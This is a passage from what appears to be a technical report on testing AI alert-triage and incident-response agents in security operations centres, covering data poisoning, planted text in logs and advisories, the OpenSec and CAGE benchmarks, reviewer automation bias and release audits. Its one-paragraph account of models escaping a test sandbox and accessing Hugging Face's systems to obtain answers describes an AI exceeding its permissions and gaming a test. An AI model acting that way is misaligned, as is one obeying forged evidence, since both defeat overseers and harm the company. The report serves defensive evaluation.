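Ikar (2024), in *Exploiting Trusted Systems*, tried to change a vulnerability's live EPSS score. EPSS counted mentions on Twitter over the previous 7, 30 and 90 days. It also recorded whether public exploit code existed, but did not assess the code's quality. Ikar chose a 2017 vulnerability with little recent activity, posted tweets about it written by ChatGPT, and created a GitHub project with "exploit" in its name that contained only an empty file. The score rose from 0.1 to 0.14, and the vulnerability moved from the 41st percentile to the 51st.

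The article calls these figures probabilities, but they are almost certainly percentages. Otherwise, more than half of all known vulnerabilities would have at least a one-in-ten chance of exploitation within a month. If so, the score rose from about 0.1% to 0.14%, a change too small to matter to a team that acts only on high scores. The test also covered only one vulnerability, had no comparison group, and was run by an employee of a company that sells a competing way to manage such risks. Ikar acknowledges that something else could have caused the rise, though the score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier.

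The experiment raised a score, but an attacker would usually prefer to lower one. That is much harder, because it means deleting other people's exploit code and discussions rather than inventing new ones. However, if a team handles only the top few items, an attacker can get a similar result by pushing decoys above the vulnerability they intend to use.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

In the two clearest real cases, both mentioned earlier, attackers tried to corrupt Gmail's spam filter and the malware labels on VirusTotal. Ikar's test involved a live public score, but a researcher ran it and it harmed nobody. The experiments on language models, agent memory and false exploit articles were all run in test environments. The 23 case studies in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's review of attacks on AI mix real incidents with proofs of concept.

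None of these works documents an intruder who deliberately got a SOC to retire a rule or mistrain its triage model. Such an attack would be hard to recognise, because the records would show only harmless alerts, reasonable closures and a sensible decision to reduce noise. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence that attackers don't try it. The evidence does establish that the conditions for such an attack exist, since SOCs narrow rules under pressure and at least one large vendor retrains on closures every week.

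### Checks on every change to the data

For every item, the team should first record who or what created it, when, from which case, and which later decisions used it. For an exception, the record should also include the reason and an expiry date. The team needs these records to find the other items that came from a bad source, but the records do not show whether an item is true, because an honest analyst who was fooled into closing a case wrongly can still leave a complete record of the closure.

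Next, the team needs a trusted test set that the system never trains on and cannot look up. Its answers should come from the staged attacks and random full investigations recommended earlier, not from routine closures. If a regulator relied on routine closures, companies that successfully play down their breaches would teach the system that such reports are minor.

A trusted set catches general damage much better than a narrow blind spot. If poisoning affects one user among 5,000, and the 149 attacks needed for the example claim involve randomly chosen users, there is only about a 3% chance that any of them involves that user. The set also becomes outdated, so the team has to add new attacks while keeping the old ones for comparison.

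Before each update goes live, the tester runs the same recorded cases through the system with the old data and with the new, and lists every decision that changed. Changes from "escalate" to "close" matter most. If an update to the example system closed 40 alerts that it used to escalate, analysts could review them all in under seven hours. This can reveal damage that doesn't show up in overall accuracy. Comparing the rules' structure is not enough, because Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that this misses 31% of the changes that narrow a rule, often a single name added to an existing list.

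The comparison won't detect poisoning that was already in the old data or attacks unlike any recorded case. To catch slow decline, the tester should also compare each update with a fixed version from several months earlier. Changes to the model need a similar comparison, but the tester should change the model and the data separately, or it will be unclear which change altered a decision.

Limiting how much one source can change a score makes poisoning harder. In the retired-rule example, the team could count harmless alerts from the same address only once when calculating precision. If all 400 extra alerts came from one new address, they would count as one, and precision would stay just below 5%. An attacker with 400 hijacked machines could still get around the limit by triggering one alert from each.

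To save memory, Microsoft's training process keeps at most 1,000 randomly chosen incidents for each combination of detectors and grade. This limit stops a flood of one kind of incident from dominating the whole training set. But if an attacker caused 49,000 of the 50,000 incidents in one of these groups, about 980 of the 1,000 kept would be the attacker's. A separate limit for each source within the group would work better.

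Finally, the team should rehearse rollback by restoring the data from before a known bad item was added and rechecking the decisions made since. Rechecking takes longer than restoring. The example system closes 9,491 alerts a day, so a month of bad data means about 285,000 closed alerts to check again. This would cost about $31,000 at the $0.11 per alert measured for the agent AIDA, and the SOC can do it only if it still has the logs. Rollback can't undo a theft, and it fails if the backup is also poisoned. It can also miss copies of the bad data, for example when an agent has summarised a false note in three later ones.

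The tester can combine these checks in one exercise on a copy of the SOC. For a month of simulated time, a red team triggers harmless alerts, plants text that the agent might save and publishes false write-ups to a private copy of the sources. Alerts are then closed, rules changed and the system retrained as usual. The red team then launches real attacks, and the tester compares the miss rate with that of an identical copy that was not poisoned. To cover this test, the example claim, which allows the attacker 1,000 extra alerts a day, would also need to state how many days before the attack this allowance applies.

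## Testing automatic responses and human review

A system that can isolate machines or disable accounts can correctly detect an attack and still do harm by acting against the wrong target. Du and Kiekintveld (2026), in *FOE-Dreamer*, describe a network where an administrator's routine health check produces a port scan that looks just like an intruder's. If an agent detects that an intruder is scanning the internal network but isolates the administrator's computer, it cuts off someone who could help and leaves the intruder connected.

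Attackers can provoke such mistakes. On systems that lock an account after several wrong passwords, anyone who knows a colleague's username can already lock that colleague out. The same trick does more damage when an AI agent has wider powers. An intruder may get the defenders to shut down a payment server just by forging signs of a break-in there.

Tests of written answers can't measure how an agent will act during a breach, because it can write a sensible plan and then act differently. *SecRespond* (2026) gives agents the disk contents of a compromised machine and grades their reports and repair plan. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) comes closer to testing actions, because agents must list each containment action and the exact machines, accounts and services it affects. Testers should instead give the agent working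 controls on a copy of the network and score what it does.

### Grading the actions

How much freedom a system should have to take an action depends on how easily the SOC can reverse the action, how many people and services it affects, and how much damage an intruder does while the SOC waits for approval. The last column below is a starting point that each SOC should adjust.

| Action | Reversible? | Reach | Cost of waiting | Who decides |
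|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record more detail on one machine | Yes | Almost none | Some lost evidence | The system |
| Isolate one laptop | Yes, within minutes | One employee | High if the intruder is spreading | The system, up to an hourly limit |
| Disable an administrator's account | Yes, if another administrator is available | Possibly the defenders themselves | High | A person, by a fast route |
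| Isolate a payment server | Yes, but some sales are lost for good | Every customer | Depends on the attack | A person |
| Restore a server from backup | Often not, because newer data and evidence may be lost | Everyone who uses it | Low once the server is isolated | A person |

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, recommends human approval for actions that have a high impact or change a system's state. It would let AI act alone only where the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible. Isolating a laptop changes its state but is also narrow and reversible, so it is unclear from the guidance whether a human should approve it.

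Testers should reverse each automatic action and time how long that takes, instead of assuming that the reversal works. Isolating a machine may also stop its logs from reaching the SIEM, and then nobody can see what the intruder does there next. Testers should also try to make the agent take every forbidden action. If an instruction in the prompt is the only safeguard, planted text may override it, but the agent can't take an action that its account lacks permission to perform.

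A regulator has similar choices. It can easily correct a request for more information, but it can't undo a public warning about a company. Someone might submit a false breach report in a competitor's name to provoke such a warning.

### A laptop and a payment server

Let p be the probability that a machine is compromised, W the cost of isolating it needlessly, and D the damage an intruder would do during the wait for approval. Isolating a machine that really is compromised also costs working time, but the SOC pays that cost either way, so it drops out of the comparison. If the reviewer always decides correctly, the expected losses are

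(1 − p)W for isolating at once, and pD for waiting.

Isolating at once is better when p > W/(W + D).

| | Laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of compromise | 80% | 80% |
| Cost of a needless isolation | £200 | £60,000 |
| Damage during a ten-minute wait | £2,000 | £8,000 |
| Expected loss if isolated at once | £40 | £12,000 |
| Expected loss after a ten-minute approval | £1,600 | £6,400 |
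| Isolate at once if p is above | 9% | 88% |

With the same evidence, the SOC should isolate the laptop immediately but wait for approval before isolating the server. These costs are invented, but a SOC can estimate its own from past outages and how fast intruders moved in past incidents.

The formula can give the wrong answer when an attacker can forge evidence, because forged evidence raises the system's estimate of p but not the true probability. If the system automatically isolates the payment server above 88%, an attacker can work out how convincing the forgery has to be. For actions this costly, the SOC should require evidence that the attacker could not have written, however confident the system is.

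Many cheap actions can also be expensive in total. Forged evidence against 300 laptops would cause needless isolations costing £60,000, as much as shutting down the payment server. An hourly limit on automatic isolations would contain that damage, but a fast-spreading real attack would also reach the limit, so the tester should try both scenarios.

### OpenSec

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) built a simulated company where a language-model agent investigates a break-in and can isolate machines, block internet domains and reset accounts. The attacker starts with a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to another machine and tries to take data out. The agent has 15 steps to stop the attack. Every scenario also contains planted text meant to influence the agent.

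The results table in a follow-up post, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), covers eight models, each tested on 40 episodes. The table below converts its percentages into counts. Containment counts as needless if it hits the wrong target, and "checked first" means the agent looked at trusted evidence about the target before acting.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with needless containment | Share of all containment actions that were wrong | Actions checked first |
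|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 39 | 44% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 37 | 28% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 31% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 39 | 24 | 17% | 35% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 | 26 | 30% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 23 | 31% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 31% | 39% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21 | 18 | 41% | 27% |

The models took at least one wrong action in 45% to 97.5% of episodes, usually alongside correct ones. The post opens by describing these as episodes the models "should have left alone", but every episode contains a real attack. Even the worst model took more right actions than wrong ones. Wrong actions are still a serious problem, since one needless isolation can shut down an important server.

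Barnes credits Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 with the most restraint because they waited longest before their first containment action. They also took needless actions in the fewest episodes, 18 each, but partly because they often took no action at all. Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing in 15 episodes, and the attacker reached the data-theft stage in all of them. It took a needless action in 72% of the 25 episodes where it did act, compared with 62% for GPT-5.2 Codex. An agent that does nothing will look careful if a test reports only needless containment, so the test has to report missed containment too.

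The post recommends measuring whether agents check evidence before acting. This helps find the cause of a mistake, but an agent can look up the right evidence and misread it, and checking doesn't predict accuracy in these results. Sonnet 4.6 checked most often and still took a needless action in 37 of 40 episodes, while GPT-5.2 Codex checked about half as often and had the smallest share of wrong actions.

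Planted text influenced agents most when it looked like ordinary SOC material. Crude commands to ignore instructions influenced actions in at most 7.5% of episodes for any model. Fake security advisories and forged log entries influenced them in 15% to 45% of episodes, with Opus 4.6 the most vulnerable. Barnes counted an attack as successful whenever an agent's action used a name or address that appeared only in the planted text.

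A total score can hide all this. OpenSec's scoring adds one point for a correct containment and subtracts half a point for a wrong one. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the penalty is capped at one point for each type of action, so wrong isolations after the second lose no more points. Missing an attack carries no penalty. In the paper's table, GPT-5.2 had the highest score of four models despite taking a needless action in 97% of episodes.

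The exact rates are uncertain. For Sonnet 4.5, the paper reports containment in 85% of episodes and needless containment in 72%, while the post reports 62.5% and 45%. These differences are probably too large to be due to chance. The models also ran with different settings, since Kimi K2.5 reasoned at length by default and the two Claude models in that edition of the index did not. Newer models may do better or worse.

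Every OpenSec episode includes both an attack and planted text, so the benchmark can't show how many of the needless actions the planted text caused. A SOC's own test should cover four situations: a real attack alone, a real attack with evidence forged against an innocent machine, harmless activity alone, and harmless activity with forged evidence. Comparing the last two shows how easily an attacker can turn the system against the company.

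### The CAGE challenges

Some researchers train a defender by reinforcement learning instead of using a language model. The CAGE challenges are competitions for such defenders, and all use a simulator called CybORG. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains that in the first two challenges the defender protects a small company network, and in the third a group of defenders protects a network of drones. The challenges score defenders against scripted attackers. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) lists the simple defenders that the organisers supply for comparison, including one that only restores machines and one that does nothing. CAGE 4 is larger, and *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) describes a team of defenders that restores machines, isolates parts of the network and sets up decoys over 500 steps.

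These scores account for the downsides of defensive actions, which is an advantage over tests that count only attacks stopped. But *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) found that they can be badly misleading. The simulator deducts a point for every order to restore a machine, even when it discards the order because the defender is still busy with an earlier one. The challenge's published reward tables don't mention this deduction, which accounts for about 40 of the 51 points that separate the two leading public defenders, KEEP and H-MARL.

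Only 45.6% of KEEP's restore orders were correct by its own criterion. When Rice and colleagues added a simple rule to supervise KEEP, 65.2% were correct. The supervised version recovered more machines but scored 333 points worse, almost entirely because the simulator deducted points for every order, including those it discarded. Choosing a defender by score alone would therefore have favored the unsupervised version, even though its restore orders were more often wrong.

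Luck also affects a defender's score. Two identical copies of a defender can differ by almost 15 points over the same 100 episodes, while fewer than five points separate first and second place on the leaderboard. Changing the attacker affects scores far more. When Rice and colleagues used an attacker that moved faster and concentrated on damage, both defenders lost about six times as many points.

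There is little evidence on how well policies trained in simulation work on real networks. Du and Kiekintveld cite an early CybORG experiment in which policies trained in the simulator succeeded only 66% of the time on a matching network of virtual machines. Real systems have login delays, actions that partly fail, services that depend on one another, and users. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that a defender trained without simulated users may learn to stop attacks by disrupting everyone's work.

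Moving an agent between two simulators can be just as hard. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained an attacking agent that won 99.1% of the time in one simulator and 47.4% in another, even after they translated its observations and actions. Defending agents may transfer better or worse than attacking ones, but a high score in one simulator isn't enough to show that an agent will work elsewhere.

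Du and Kiekintveld avoid the problem by training directly on a network of eight virtual machines with simulated users. After three days, their defender's losses were about half those of two standard methods. They tested it against two scripted attackers, but not against attackers who adapt to the defender or interfere with its learning, who matter most for this report's claim.

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of transfer in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They trained defenders in simulation and ran them for two hours against an automated attacker on a network of 37 virtual machines with simulated users. The defenders could switch a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network. One learned defender consistently beat a hand-written policy that acted on every alert. The hand-written policy stopped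 the attacker but disrupted a lot of ordinary work.

Five people with experience reading logs did the same task. They had the lowest total cost and handled false alarms better than any of the automatic defenders. The study was small and used only one network, but it tested the automatic defenders on real software alongside human operators. Rice and colleagues know of no defender trained by reinforcement learning that controls responses in a production network. A SOC that is offered one should ask for results on a network like its own, with ordinary users active throughout.

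### What happens to an analyst's judgement

Asking a person to approve an action helps only if they notice when the recommendation is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. It can lead people to accept bad advice or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The SOC practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed worried that, as they delegate more to language models, over-reliance would make missed attacks their main concern instead of false alarms.

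The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. Many approval screens have the same flaw, because reviewers can approve with one click but must write an explanation to refuse.

Experts may be less prone to automation bias than the public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did realistic work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds than members of the public of following wrong AI advice on an identification task. Results from students or online volunteers may therefore exaggerate the problem in a SOC.

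*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) found a large effect in a controlled trial with professional analysts. The trial tested an agent made by Microsoft, Bono's employer. Each of 167 outside analysts sorted 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group of 52 worked without AI. The other 59 received the emails in the agent's order but did not know that the agent existed. The agent made no mistakes on the study's emails, so Bono added one false alarm and one missed threat to each analyst's queue, with plausible reasons attached.

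| Agent's wrong verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict and got it wrong | Analysts without AI who got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a malicious email harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Calls a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |

Seeing the agent's wrong dismissal nearly tripled the analysts' miss rate. For false alarms the difference was small and could be chance, so Bono concludes that analysts do not simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts. The trial supports that conclusion only weakly, because each analyst saw a single false alarm and the true effect could be an increase of as much as about 25 percentage points. The control group's result also shows that reviewers can fail without any bias, because some cases are hard. For anyone planning to have people approve containment, it is more useful to know that analysts in both groups failed to recognize about half of the false alarms.

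Bono recommends letting the agent close the emails it calls harmless, since analysts mostly agree with it. That saves a lot of time, and the product already works this way. But analysts who saw the agent's wrong dismissals still caught 54% of those threats, and they would have caught none if the agent had closed the emails itself. Analysts without AI caught 83%, so a SOC could instead try showing the verdict only after the analyst has made a first decision, using a sample of closures to see how many more threats analysts catch.

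### Measuring the reviewers

A SOC can measure its reviewers with seeded tests, which are cases with known answers placed in the live queue. If the tester seeds 50 wrong recommendations and the reviewers catch 30, they miss 40%. With only 50 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 54%.

It's tempting to multiply this by the system's error rate. The example system used throughout this report misses 5% of attacks, and 40% of 5% is 2%, exactly the limit in the example claim. But the calculation assumes that reviewers catch the system's real mistakes as often as they catch the seeded ones. The correct formula is

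share of attacks that pass both = P(system misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the system missed)

An attacker who plants a cover story can raise both the share of attacks the system closes and the share of those closures that reviewers accept. Suppose a note about approved maintenance makes the system close 30% of attacks. The system's summary repeats the note, and reviewers who read the summary accept 90% of those closures. Then 27% of attacks get past both the system and the reviewers. Using the 40% acceptance rate from the seeded test would have predicted only 12%.

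*Agentic Cloud Decoys* warns that analysts may trust false evidence because it comes from an AI agent whose other findings are sound. A second agent that reviews the first can also be misled if it reads the same planted text. Human reviewers can do better if they check the first agent's account against the company's own records.

The tester should run attacks with planted text through the whole process, show reviewers exactly what the system produces, and count the attacks that get past both the system and the reviewers. The tester should also seed separate cases for ordinary mistakes and for wrong recommendations to act, since a reviewer who notices a bad closure may still approve a needless isolation. If the reviewer approves a seeded isolation, the software must record the decision without carrying it out.

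The test should also include correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 50 wrong ones. A second group of reviewers should judge the same cases without the system's advice. If both groups do equally badly, the reviewers need better evidence or training. If only the advised group does badly, the SOC should change how and when the advice appears. The seeded cases should be rare, because reviewers who see a wrong recommendation every few minutes will probably pay closer attention than usual.

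The reviewers' error rate also changes the payment-server calculation. If they approve 40% of needless isolations, waiting for approval costs the original £6,400 plus 0.2 × 0.4 × £60,000, or £11,200, which is only slightly less than the £12,000 for isolating at once. If they also refuse some isolations that the SOC needs, waiting could easily become the worse choice.

### How long an approval takes

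Bono's analysts took about two minutes per email, or 50.5 minutes for 25 emails with the agent and 56.9 without. His table labels the times as seconds, but the figures are consistent only if they are in minutes. Approving the isolation of a server should take longer than reviewing an email. Even at two minutes per request, a reviewer can handle only 30 an hour, and delays become long well before requests arrive at that rate.

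If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard estimate of the average time from request to decision is

1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of requests a reviewer can decide in an hour and λ the number that arrive.

| Requests per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 15 | 4 minutes |
| 24 | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 1 hour |

At 24 requests an hour, the ten-minute wait in the payment-server example is realistic. Three more requests an hour would double the wait to twenty minutes. If the damage grows steadily, the expected cost would then be £12,800 even with a perfect reviewer, and isolating the server immediately would be cheaper. An attacker who can trigger a few extra requests can therefore remove the benefit of human review. The SOC can defend against this by moving urgent, high-value cases to the front of the queue and letting the system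 handle laptops without review.

Reviewers may also read less when the queue is long. The tester should measure how many wrong recommendations they catch at several queue lengths and at different hours of a shift, including some nights. The tester should also check what the system does when nobody answers a request. If it acts by itself once the request expires, an attacker can trigger an unreviewed action by choosing an hour when nobody is watching. If it does nothing, a real intruder can avoid a response by striking at such an hour.

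### Should a person approve every step?

Practitioners disagree about how much human review automatic responses need, and many who speak publicly have something to sell. IT-Online quotes Sasha Slankamenac of Dariel, a technology supplier, who argues that requiring a person to approve every step brings back the delay automation was supposed to remove. He would let the system act alone when an action has limited impact and is easy to undo, while people set the limits and approve serious actions. He suggests that a company might accept errors in 1% or 2% of automatic actions.

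Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, written from the vendor Exaforce's point of view, goes further and claims that a growing number of organisations let AI take response actions within limits they have set. Its main example is a customer that cut its average investigation time by 95%. This figure comes from the vendor and measures the speed of investigations, so it is not evidence that the system's actions are correct.

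Thurner and colleagues interviewed an analyst who had no product to promote and also thought delay was the greater risk. He said an account locked by mistake is "not a big deal" because an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another analyst in the study thought automated responses were too risky and doubted they were feasible. Several security chiefs said they have no choice but to automate because of the number of alerts.

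The strongest objection to automatic action is that agents don't understand the business. In an interview with SC Media, Priyesh Bansal, a product leader at the AI computing company Cerebras Systems, said that an agent may identify an anomaly correctly without understanding the consequences of acting on it. Engineers often have to prepare before anyone can safely change a production system, so an agent that immediately carries out even a sound recommendation may cause more disruption than the original problem.

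Much of this disagreement arises because the analyst who fears delay is thinking of locking a user account, while Bansal is thinking of acting on a production system. Both can be right, as the examples of the laptop and the payment server show. The hard cases fall between these, such as an administrator's account during an incident, where a needless action and a delay could both do serious harm.

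Test results can narrow the remaining disagreement. In OpenSec, even the most accurate model chose the wrong target in about 17% of its containment actions, far above the 1% or 2% that Slankamenac would accept. OpenSec is deliberately hard, with misleading text in every episode, and an agent limited to isolating laptops might do much better. But a SOC facing an attacker who forges evidence would need to see that lower error rate on its own network before removing the approval step. If its reviewers let through half of the wrong recommendations, as Bono's analysts did with false alarms, keeping the approval step won't reduce the error rate from 17% to 2% either.

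## Deciding on release and checking the system in use

After testing, someone has to decide whether the results justify letting the system close alerts that nobody else will read. An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Its author has to explain why each result supports the claim, so a reader who disagrees can point to the step that fails. Engineers have long written similar cases for nuclear plants and railways.

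An assurance case needs more than a list of safeguards. It should cite what happened when testers attacked the guardrails, which constrain what the model does. In Computer Weekly's *Confidence in AI-powered cyber must be earned, not assumed*, Haris Pylarinos, chief executive of the security company Hack The Box, argues that guardrails are necessary but are not evidence of resilience. His company stands to benefit from more testing, but his point is sound.

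### An assurance case for low-severity alerts

The example system misses 5% of attacks, so nobody could honestly make a case for the 2% claim. Suppose the SOC replaces it with a better system and wants the new one to close low-severity web-server alerts without review. The case below and its results are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system may close low-severity web-server alerts without review. It dismisses at most 2% of attacks of each of ten listed types, and its escalations take at most 100 analyst hours a day. |
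| Conditions | The server holds no customer data. The attacker is outside the network and has the access, extra alerts and 500 tries allowed in the example claim. Failed investigations go to a person. The model, prompt, tools, log format and detection rules stay as tested. The case expires after six months. |
| Argument | An attack can escape if the system misjudges it unaided, if planted text misleads the system, if its alerts wait too long, or if corrupted data changes the decision. Testers tried all four and the results stayed within the limits. |
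| Results that defeat it | The system misses two seeded attacks in a week. It closes every alert from a real intrusion. Someone finds test answers in its training data. A condition no longer holds. |

The evidence and the doubts belong side by side, because each test leaves a different gap.

| Test | Result | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 236 ordinary attacks of each type | At most one miss for any type | With ten types, one may have passed by luck |
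| 149 attacks of each type with planted text, revised up to 500 times | No attack closed | A stronger attacking model might succeed |
| Floods of 1,000 extra alerts a day, with real attacks among them | At most 94 analyst hours a day, and an analyst opened every attack within four hours | Analysts knew that an exercise was under way |
| A month of poisoning on a copy of the SOC | No listed attack newly closed | A patient attacker could take a year |
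| Two months of silent running on live logs | Same miss rates as on the copy | Real attackers had no reactions to learn from |

An attack type with a true miss rate of 2% has about a 5% chance of passing its test by luck. If all ten types were that bad, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%. To keep that chance below 5%, the tester needs 99.5% confidence for each type, which takes 263 attacks of each type without a miss.

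Two kinds of result can defeat the case. A missed intrusion is evidence against the claim, while leaked test answers remove a reason to believe it without showing that it is false. The SOC should list both kinds before testing starts, because it is easy to explain away a bad result once a project has a launch date.

The weakest part of this case is the term "low-severity". An attacker who learns that the system closes low-severity alerts without review will look for attacks that raise only those alerts, so the list of ten types has to include whole attacks of this kind. Someone other than the author should also check whether the argument omits any way for an attack to escape, including combinations such as planted text sent during a flood.

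A system can miss more attacks than claimed and still improve on current practice. If analysts reach only 70% of low-severity alerts, they miss about 30% of the attacks that raise only one such alert, so a system that misses 5% would catch more. But overworked analysts probably miss different attacks on different days, while an automated system may miss the same attack every time, and an attacker with a copy of the system can find that attack in advance. The SOC could reasonably release the system on servers where it can accept that risk. It should then change the claim to 5% rather than keep the 2% claim with an exception.

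### Four stages of release

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies, recommends giving agents access and autonomy in phases and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand their scope or roll it back. It leaves the thresholds to each organisation. The table gives some thresholds for the example SOC.

| Stage | What the SOC must show first | What sends the system back |
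|---|---|---|
| Silent: it judges live alerts, but nobody sees or uses its verdicts | It passed the tests on a copy, and its account can only read | Frequent failed searches or timeouts, or costs far above plan |
| Advising: analysts see its verdicts and decide | It meets the 2% limit for seeded attacks on live logs | Analysts with advice miss more seeded attacks than analysts without |
| Dismissing one class of alert | The assurance case for that class holds, and the fallback works | Any result that defeats the case |
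| Acting within limits | Its rate of needless containment is acceptable, and staff have reversed every permitted action in rehearsal | Any action outside its limits, or one that staff cannot reverse in the planned time |

Silent running is a good time for heavy testing, because analysts don't have to deal with the results. The 1,490 attacks needed to test ten types come to about 25 a day over two months. This stage also exposes practical problems that may not appear in a copy, such as very long logs. When the system and an analyst disagree about a real alert, a second analyst should investigate without knowing who gave which answer. Some alerts that the system and the first analyst both closed need checking too, since both may have missed the same attack.

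The system has to be unable to act at this stage, even if it tries. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI's models, running without their usual safeguards, exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out of their test environment and reach the internet. They then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to get the solution to their test. A triage agent has a much narrower task, but its account should still lack permission to act. The Directorate also recommends that agents have no write access to logs, which would prevent a manipulated agent from erasing the evidence.

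The advising stage can cause harm even though people make the decisions. A wrong "harmless" verdict made the analysts in Bono's study much more likely to miss a threat, so the SOC needs a comparison group that gets no advice.

When the system starts dismissing a class of alerts, the SOC can let it close a random tenth of them and have analysts review its verdicts on the rest. Because the selection is random, an attacker can't tell in advance which alerts a person will read. If the two groups look alike after a month, the SOC can raise the system's share to half and then to all.

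Sending the system back is possible only if something else can take over its work. If the class contains 4,000 alerts a day, analysts would need about 667 hours a day to read them at ten minutes each, so the realistic fallback is an earlier version or a list of rules, and it will probably be weaker. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing how defence continues when an AI tool fails. For a triage system, that test should include an attacker who deliberately causes the failure, for example with logs too long for the model, and then attacks while the fallback is running.

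Each new class of alert and each new action needs its own assurance case. For example, a good record on web alerts is little evidence that the system will respond well to stolen passwords.

### Why random audits cannot confirm rare misses

When attacks are rare, investigating a random sample of the alerts the system closes is a poor way to check it in use.

The example system closes 9,491 alerts on an average day. Suppose analysts fully investigate 300 of them and find no attack. The 95% upper limit on the share of closures that came from attacks is

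1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

That share of 9,491 is about 94 missed attack alerts a day, but the SOC expects only ten attack alerts a day in total. The audit has ruled out only failures that nobody thought possible. Even if the system closed all ten, the sample would contain none of them on about 73% of days:

(1 − 300/9,500)¹⁰ ≈ 0.73

Under the 2% claim, the system can miss one attack alert every five days, or about one in every 47,000 closures. To confirm that by random audit, analysts would have to investigate about 142,000 closures without finding an attack. At 300 a day, this would take more than 15 months and nearly 24,000 analyst hours, and the system would probably change several times before they finished. The calculation assumes the analysts recognise every attack they see.

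Small random audits are still useful for finding common faults. If 5% of closures rest on a failed search, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. A sample of that size is also useful to a regulator, because breach reports are likely to deserve investigation far more often than alerts turn out to be attacks. If officers fully investigate 60 closed reports and none needed more work, then probably fewer than 5% of all closed reports did.

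### Seeded attacks, risk-based samples and discovered breaches

Other checks can find some of the misses that random audits don't, but each has its own blind spot.

| Check | What it can find | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Common faults | Rare misses |
| Sampling by risk | Misses where the SOC expects them | Misses elsewhere |
| Seeded attacks | A lower catch rate for known attacks | Attacks nobody has thought of |
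| Discovered breaches | Real misses, including new kinds | Intrusions that nobody discovers |

Sampling by risk means auditing some closures more often than others. The SOC might give priority to cases with a failed search, a score close to the threshold, a valuable machine, or a benign verdict that depends on text from the visitor. Suppose 491 of the day's closures meet one of these criteria. Analysts audit 200 of them and 100 of the other 9,000. If 80% of misses are in the priority group, the chance of finding any one miss is

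0.8 × 200/491 + 0.2 × 100/9,000 ≈ 33%

A purely random sample of 300 would have about a 3% chance of including a given miss. At one miss every two days, the SOC would find one about every nine weeks with random sampling, compared with about every six days when it uses the criteria. But if the attacker knows the criteria and avoids them, the chance falls to about 1%, worse than random, so some audits are kept for cases that don't meet the criteria.

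The results also need weighting. Analysts audit two in five closures in the priority group, so each miss they find there represents about 2.5 misses. Each miss found in the other group represents 90. A SOC that added up the misses without weighting them would badly underestimate the total.

Seeded attacks avoid the problem of rarity because the tester supplies them. If the tester launches five a day, the SOC gets 35 results a week. Under the assurance case above, two misses in one week send the system back.

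| True miss rate | Chance of two or more misses in a week |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 3% | 28% |
| 10% | 88% |

A system that meets its limit comfortably will therefore trigger a false alarm about once every 20 weeks, and the SOC will usually notice a serious decline within a week. A smaller rise to 3%, which still breaks the limit, would take three or four weeks to notice on average. The tester should also keep totals for each type of attack over several months, since poor results on one type may not show in the weekly figure.

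Seeded attacks test more of the system when the tester sends real requests to a decoy server, because these pass through the logging, the SIEM and the detection rules. An alert pasted into the queue skips all three. The requests should come from varied addresses, or the system may learn to recognise the tester. Someone outside the triage team should hold the list of seeded attacks, stop the system from acting on them, and remove them from later training data. Analysts must treat every case as real until that person confirms otherwise, because an intruder could make an attack look like a test.

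Only a discovered breach shows how the system handled an attack that no tester planned. After each one, the SOC should check what the system did with every alert the intruder triggered. Intrusions that experienced analysts find by searching the network independently are useful in the same way. If they find 20 in a year and the system had escalated 18, it missed 10% of those attacks, but its underlying miss rate could be from about 1% to 32%. The analysts will also tend to find intruders who left clear traces.

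Missed intrusions are often discovered late. If the SOC keeps logs for 90 days and a customer reports stolen data after 120, nobody can tell whether the system closed the first alert. A SOC that lets the system close alerts needs to keep the system's inputs, searches and verdicts for at least as long as intrusions typically go unnoticed. A year without a discovered breach is weak evidence that the system misses few attacks, because the attacks it missed may still be undiscovered.

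### Changes that void the evidence

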